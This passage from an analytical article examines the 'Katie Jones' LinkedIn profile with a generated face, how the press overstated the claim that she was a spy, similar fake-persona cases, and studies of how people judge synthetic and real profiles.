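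Personas like Jones are still in use. In November 2025, Britain's MI5 warned in an alert quoted by Firstpost that Chinese officers use false LinkedIn identities and are interested in "understanding networks, to identify potential sources of information". This gives some support to the idea that a state might collect connections for their own sake. *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’* reports that one of the recruiter profiles MI5 named, "Amanda Qiu", carried pictures that seemed to be AI-generated, including one of a book with its cover printed across its middle pages. But unlike Jones, Qiu wrote to at least one target and offered him part-time work.

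A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry told The Record that the alleged Chinese espionage threat was "entirely fabricated" and called the Five Eyes the world's largest intelligence network. This blanket denial carries little weight against Yeo's guilty plea or the evidence in Mallory's case. Nobody has formally accused China or any other government of being behind the Jones profile.

### Why outsiders could not identify the operator

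Investigators usually attribute an operation by linking it to something they already know, such as a server, a piece of malware, a writing style or another fake account. The Jones profile offered very few such links. There are no known messages from the account, and whoever ran it did not reply when Satter wrote.

The most useful records are the login and device logs, which belong to LinkedIn. Giles and colleagues liken the platforms to airlines refusing to release passenger lists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The comparison goes too far for Jones, since no account of the case mentions a legal demand for her records, let alone a refusal.

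The logs might not have settled the matter. A careful operator can connect through a rented server in another country, and an IP address doesn't identify who is paying the operator. LinkedIn would have had a better chance of finding other accounts used on the same device, which could show whether Jones was part of a larger operation. A LinkedIn spokeswoman told the New York Times that a company team acts on information from sources including government agencies, so officials may have discussed Jones with the company privately, though neither side has disclosed any such discussion.

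Other fake LinkedIn profiles have also been hard to trace. Krebs on Security (2022) reported in September that someone had created many LinkedIn profiles of invented chief information security officers at some of the world's largest companies. Investigators had a network of profiles to compare, but it was still unclear who had made them or why.

Giles and colleagues, who finished their study in September 2019, wrote that nobody knew who had created Katie Jones or why. No government, company or researcher appears to have publicly identified the operator since.

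### How the suspicion became a fact

Many readers probably still came away believing that Jones was a spy. The overstatement began with the AP's headline, "Experts: Spy used AI-generated face to connect with targets". None of the experts Satter named goes that far in the article. Parello-Plesner gave a hedged opinion, and Mario Klingemann and Hao Li commented on the photograph.

HeraldNet reprinted the story but dropped "Experts:" from the headline, which turned the claim into a plain assertion. Gizmodo's *Spy Used AI to Create Fake LinkedIn Photo to Fool Targets* said experts had found a case of a spy using a generated face. Futurism's *The Spy Who Deepfaked Me* had the line "A Spy Used a Deepfake Photo to Infiltrate LinkedIn Networks" above an article that said only that Jones "may" have been a spy's persona. MIT Technology Review also wrote "may have", but credited the AP with identifying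 a "likely front" for espionage. PCMag was more careful. Its headline said the profile "tried to schmooze" with Washington insiders, and it mentioned spies only in the text, with a "may".

Researchers later repeated the claim in passing. *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (2021) states that synthetic faces had appeared on LinkedIn "in attempts to develop relationships with users who may possess sensitive information". This description fits Jones, but it presents a guess about the operator's purpose as fact. Wong wrote that, according to open reporting, AI-generated images had been "a key enabler for espionage". *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* is better on this point because it mentions only efforts to connect with unsuspecting users.

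The most official version of the claim appears in a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2019). Published four months after the AP story, it refers to "evidence that foreign intelligence operatives have used deep fake photos" on fake accounts to try to recruit Western sources. It gives no source and does not name Jones, so it may refer to another case. If the passage is about Jones, it wrongly treats the involvement of foreign operatives as established, and the claim of attempted recruitment has no support, because nobody has reported receiving a message. The 2023 version of the briefing repeats the sentence without the word "Western" and still gives no source.

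## What the synthetic face added, and what came after

The people who accepted Jones's invitations gave reasons that had little to do with how her picture was made. Paul Winfree told Satter that he accepts every request he gets. Lionel Fatton, who teaches East Asian affairs at Webster University in Geneva, remembered hesitating because he didn't know her. "And then I thought, 'What's the harm?'" he said. Giles and colleagues quote a US Army officer who did mention her appearance: "I clicked on the link because she was hot."

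Winfree would presumably have accepted Jones with any picture. Fatton may have found the photograph reassuring, but he doesn't mention it. Only the officer gave a reason that depends on the face, and a stolen photograph of an attractive woman would have worked on him just as well. These are recollections, and people don't always know what swayed them or want to admit it to a reporter. Still, nothing anyone said suggests that the deception needed a synthetic face.

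An older case points the same way. In December 2009 Thomas Ryan, a security specialist, invented "Robin Sage", a 25-year-old "cyberthreat analyst" at a US Navy command with a claimed ten years' experience. He used photos from a pornography-related website. Within 28 days she had connections across the US military, government and defence industry, and had received dinner invitations, offers of consulting work and private documents to review. On the second day, several people discovered she was fake by trying her phone number or asking the alumni network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, her supposed university, but others kept connecting with her. Robin Sage got much further than Jones is known to have, though Ryan actively courted his targets and nobody knows whether Jones's operator did.

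### A picture with no original

A synthetic face has one practical advantage over a stolen photograph because there is no original to find. In Reuters' *Deepfake used to attack activist couple shows new disinformation frontier* (2020), Dan Brahmy, whose company Cyabra detects such images, compared tracing one to looking for a needle in a haystack, "except the needle doesn't exist".

The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because stolen photographs can also escape a search, as the "Sean Brown" picture did.

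People also disagree about what an empty search result means. Giles and colleagues treat it as a warning sign, but the digital-literacy teacher Mike Caulfield described how it can reassure people. In *Network Heuristics*, Caulfield (2019) examined "Maisy Kinsley", a supposed freelance reporter. The Global Investigative Journalism Network later republished his post as *With the Proliferation of Fake Profiles, Old School Vetting Signals Don’t Work*. In that version, he lists her unique headshot among the signals in her favour, since it was less likely to be stolen, but then dismisses the signal because anyone can generate a unique face in seconds.

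An empty search result was more suspicious for Jones than for most people because her CV claimed years as a fellow at a prominent think tank, and someone with that background would normally have a staff portrait or conference photograph online.

### Whether people accept generated profiles

*DeepPhish*, a 2022 study by Mink, Luo and colleagues that cites the Jones case, tested how people respond to LinkedIn invitations from generated profiles. The researchers recruited 286 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant played a project manager whose company had just merged with another, and received invitations from three supposed new colleagues.

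One of the three profiles had a real photograph and a consistent CV. The other two each had one of four faults:

- a generated face with visible flaws
- a clean generated face that looked too young for the career described
- a machine-written summary full of repetition and errors
- a machine-written summary that contradicted the rest of the CV

The profiles with faulty summaries had real photographs. The study also varied the warnings. Some participants received none, some heard only that AI might have generated some profiles, and some heard this and also went through a tutorial on the usual flaws.

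Without a warning, participants accepted 90 per cent of the consistent profiles and between 79 and 85 per cent of the faulty ones. With a warning, acceptance of some faulty profiles fell as low as 43 per cent. In the statistical model, participants who received no warning had about twice the odds of accepting a profile as those who received the brief warning. The tutorial made no clear further difference.

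Across all the warning levels, a visibly flawed face cut the odds of acceptance by almost four-fifths compared with the consistent profile. Faces that had no visible flaws but looked too young for the profile reduced the odds much less, and only one participant explicitly noticed the mismatch in age. The experiment suggests that a good synthetic face loses few acceptances at best, and it gives no reason to think that one attracts more acceptances than a photograph of a real person.

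When Mink and colleagues asked participants what had influenced their ratings, 56 per cent of the answers mentioned work experience and only 18 per cent the photograph. Twelve per cent of participants clicked to enlarge the picture without a warning, compared with 40 per cent after the tutorial. Jones's picture was flawed too, but her invented career at CSIS probably mattered more to the Russia specialists she approached.

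In a second experiment, Mink and colleagues showed 101 new participants the four faulty kinds of profile alongside 30 ordinary fakes collected from LinkedIn, which had no sign of generated pictures or text. Participants accepted 66 per cent of the ordinary fakes and between 76 and 96 per cent of the others. The higher rates don't show that synthetic faces are more convincing, because the two sets differed in their text as well as their pictures. The 96 per cent rate was for profiles that combined a real person's photograph with clumsy machine-written prose. A better test would keep the CV the same and vary only the picture, showing some participants a stolen photograph and others a clean synthetic face of the right age.

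The acceptance rates shouldn't be applied to Jones either. Nobody knows how many people turned Jones down. A merger is also a good reason to accept strangers, and some participants felt obliged to connect with new colleagues. One thought there was "nothing to lose" by accepting, which is close to what Fatton told Satter.

### Real people mistaken for fakes

Telling people to be more suspicious can make them doubt real photographs. After the tutorial, one participant in the 2022 experiment mistook a glint on a real woman's tooth for a glitch. Another thought a shoulder at the edge of the same photograph was anatomically impossible, but it belonged to someone standing beside her. Such mistakes appeared in only about 2 per cent of the answers about profiles with real photographs.

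People mistook real profiles for artificial ones far more often in a later study that asked them directly whether each profile was artificial. Mink, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *It’s Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, gathered 160 profiles from LinkedIn users who had agreed to take part. They then explained computer-generated profiles to 695 people and asked each of them to judge 23, the first five for practice. Every profile was real, but participants rated 40.8 per cent as artificial.

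That figure does not estimate how often this happens on LinkedIn, because the researchers deliberately led participants to expect some fake profiles. They wanted to see which real people would come under suspicion. Participants saw only the written summary, only the photograph and first name, or all three. The table gives the percentage of profiles they judged artificial.

| Owner of the profile | Summary only | Photograph and name only | All three |
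|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 44.3 | 28.4 | 36.3 |
| Black men | 45.2 | 34.3 | 41.7 |
| White women | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.6 |
| White men | 44.5 | 43.6 | 45.8 |

When participants saw only the summary, they treated the four groups similarly. When they also saw a face and a name, they were noticeably less likely to call Black people's profiles artificial, and least likely to call Black women's profiles artificial. They also trusted people of their own race and gender somewhat more, judging 33.1 per cent of those profiles artificial from the photograph and name, compared with 38.4 per cent of the rest. Mink and colleagues found that many participants drew on racial and gender stereotypes when explaining their decisions.

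Caulfield had made a similar point with one example. A man named Shepard, who photographed dogs and made paper hats, looked like an obvious invention to people investigating Maisy Kinsley's LinkedIn connections. One of them phoned his studio and found that he was real. For Kinsley, Caulfield recommends ignoring the hair, the photograph and the gaps in her CV, and checking whether she had ever published anything. She claimed to have written for Bloomberg, but a Google News search found no articles by or about her. Mustaffa's search for Jones's publications followed the same logic. This kind of check is less likely to go wrong because a long publication record is hard to fake, and looking for one doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a reporter or a Russia fellow looks like.

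### Whether Jones was the first

Some accounts of synthetic faces start with Katie Jones, but Giles and colleagues said only that hers "may be" the first malign influence campaign on record to use one.

Caulfield published his post about Maisy Kinsley on 28 March 2019, eleven weeks before the AP story and the same month Jones became active. Kinsley had a Twitter account, a professional-looking website and a LinkedIn profile with 194 connections, nearly four times as many as Jones. According to Caulfield, someone using the persona had reportedly been following investors betting against Tesla and had allegedly approached them for information. He says machine learning generated her photograph but cites no forensic examination.

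If he is right about the photograph, Jones was not the first publicly described LinkedIn persona with a synthetic face, and there may well be examples earlier than Kinsley. The narrower claim by Giles and colleagues could still be true, depending on what counts as a malign influence campaign. Caulfield was cautious about the purpose of the Kinsley persona, and nobody has established the purpose of the Jones profile, so neither clearly qualifies. Jones was more plausibly the first such case to attract worldwide attention, largely because of her connections in Washington and the AP's headline.

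### Who else has used synthetic faces

"Oliver Taylor" appeared at the end of 2019. He was supposedly a politics-loving student at the University of Birmingham and placed about half a dozen opinion articles and blog posts with outlets including the *Jerusalem Post* and the *Times of Israel*. According to the charity War on Want, articles published under his name in April 2020 in *The Algemeiner*, an American Jewish newspaper, and on the Israeli site Arutz Sheva made false allegations about Ryvka Barnard, a member of the charity's staff, and her husband, the academic Mazen Masri. The *Algemeiner* article called them "known terrorist sympathizers", which they deny.

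Masri looked up Taylor's photograph and felt something about the face was off. He alerted Reuters, whose reporters ran much the same checks as Satter had. The university had no record of Taylor, his phone number led to an error message, and six experts said the picture had the characteristics of a deepfake. Farid pointed to distortions in the background and glitches around the collar. Klingemann, who had been "convinced" about Jones, was "100 percent sure" this time. The technical evidence was stronger than in the Jones case because experts also analyzed the picture with forensic software.

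Taylor published articles under his invented identity, whereas Jones is only known to have collected connections. He e-mailed two of the papers to protest when they deleted his work. But his face probably did little to get him published. Editors at the *Jerusalem Post* and *The Algemeiner* said he had pitched to them by e-mail and asked for no payment, and that they had not tried hard to check who he was. Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes or not* (2020) calls the image "just an afterthought" that someone probably took from a free website. That is plausible, and the picture may have done Taylor's operator more harm than good, since it helped to expose him. Reuters could not establish who was behind Taylor. Masri had helped to launch a lawsuit against the surveillance company NSO, which might suggest a motive but is not evidence of who wrote the articles.

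The best-documented use of synthetic faces on LinkedIn is more mundane sales outreach. *This salesperson does not exist* (Goldstein and DiResta, 2022) describes a pitch that one of the researchers received on 13 December 2021 from "Keenan Ramsey", who claimed to work for the communications company RingCentral. Ramsey's photo showed an earring in only one ear, and the researchers found the same face, with a different background, on a website that offers generated portraits. A few days after the pitch, a real RingCentral employee followed up on the message from their supposed colleague.

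The researchers worked outwards from Ramsey, using LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" suggestions and companies' staff pages, and stopped when they had 1,003 profiles. The profiles listed at least 63 current employers and more than 250 universities. Sensity, which makes detection software, tested 975 of the pictures, and its model classified 968 of them as GAN-generated, each with more than 90 per cent confidence. Some profiles seemed to move from one client to the next, and at least one marketing firm openly advertised "AI-generated avatars" for contacting customers. Hiring a marketing firm lets a company benefit from fake salespeople while claiming not to have known about them.

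Goldstein and DiResta's sample shows that a convincing career and a generated face are cheap enough for routine marketing, so they are poor evidence that an intelligence service is behind a profile. The sample can't show what share of LinkedIn's synthetic faces belong to sales teams or spies, because the researchers started with a sales account and followed its links, which made them likely to find more salespeople. The sales profiles behaved differently from Jones. They joined groups, liked more than 60,000 posts and sent pitches, while nobody has reported a pitch from her.

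*Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* documents cruder uses on Twitter. Its collection of 1,420 accounts includes 246 that replied to strangers with fabricated screenshots of Elon Musk's posts, directing them to scam websites. Another 67 used ChatGPT to write their replies and were recognisable by phrases such as "as an AI language model". The largest group, with 1,066 accounts, reposted messages from Musk, Fox News, the US president and a distributor of Japanese cartoons, for reasons the researchers could not determine. The researchers and another Twitter user had found these groups through their suspicious behaviour, so the collection probably underrepresents quiet accounts like Jones's.

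The same researchers examined a separate random sample of 254,275 Twitter accounts. They judged 54 of the profile pictures highly likely to be synthetic and 113 at least likely to be. This gave a lower bound of 0.021 to 0.044 per cent of active users with synthetic profile pictures, or between about 8,500 and 17,900 of the roughly 40 million accounts active on a typical day. They warn that results from Twitter may not hold for LinkedIn, where outsiders can't collect a comparable sample.

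Political operations have also used synthetic faces. In December 2019, six months after the Jones story, the research company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab exposed a network on Facebook and Instagram. Goldstein and DiResta report that these investigators had never seen generated profile pictures used on such a scale. Later operations used such pictures to campaign against independence for West Papua or to pose as American journalists. Governments did not run all of these operations, but the 2022 acceptance study cites investigations that found generated profiles in Russian-run campaigns aimed at Americans.

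The closest later parallel to Jones is "Amanda Qiu", a recruiter profile that MI5 linked to Chinese intelligence. Its pictures were apparently AI-generated, so states seem to use such pictures, as scammers and sales teams do.

### What LinkedIn could check

In 2019 Giles and colleagues complained that LinkedIn did not tell employers when someone opened an account claiming to work for them. They saw no obvious reason for this but suspected a commercial one, since anything that slows new registrations conflicts with the company's business model. Knake, writing about Sean Brown the same year, proposed stricter checks. Members would confirm an e-mail address at the employer's domain before listing a job there, organisations could approve or refuse such claims, and new users in the United States would prove their identity. Facebook already checked the identity of people who placed political advertisements,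 and Knake had found the process painless.

Three years later, Goldstein and DiResta were still recommending that LinkedIn notify employers and display a symbol beside jobs that a company had confirmed. They wanted both features to be optional because a large employer might not want the extra work. By then, companies could register their e-mail domain, and employees who confirmed an address at that domain could see an internal page and post job openings. Other members could not see who had passed this check. LinkedIn has since introduced visible verification of identity and workplace.

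A compulsory e-mail check would probably have stopped Jones from listing CSIS as her current employer, although she could still have claimed to be a former fellow or an independent researcher. Notification would have alerted CSIS in March instead of April, but by Giles and colleagues' account it took no further action when it did find out. Software that rejects synthetic faces might have caught her picture, but the operator could then have stolen a photograph, as Ryan did for Robin Sage. An optional badge helps only people who look for it. Fatton, who hesitated, might have noticed that Jones didn't have one, but Winfree almost certainly would not have, because he was approving many invitations at once on one of his rare visits to the site.
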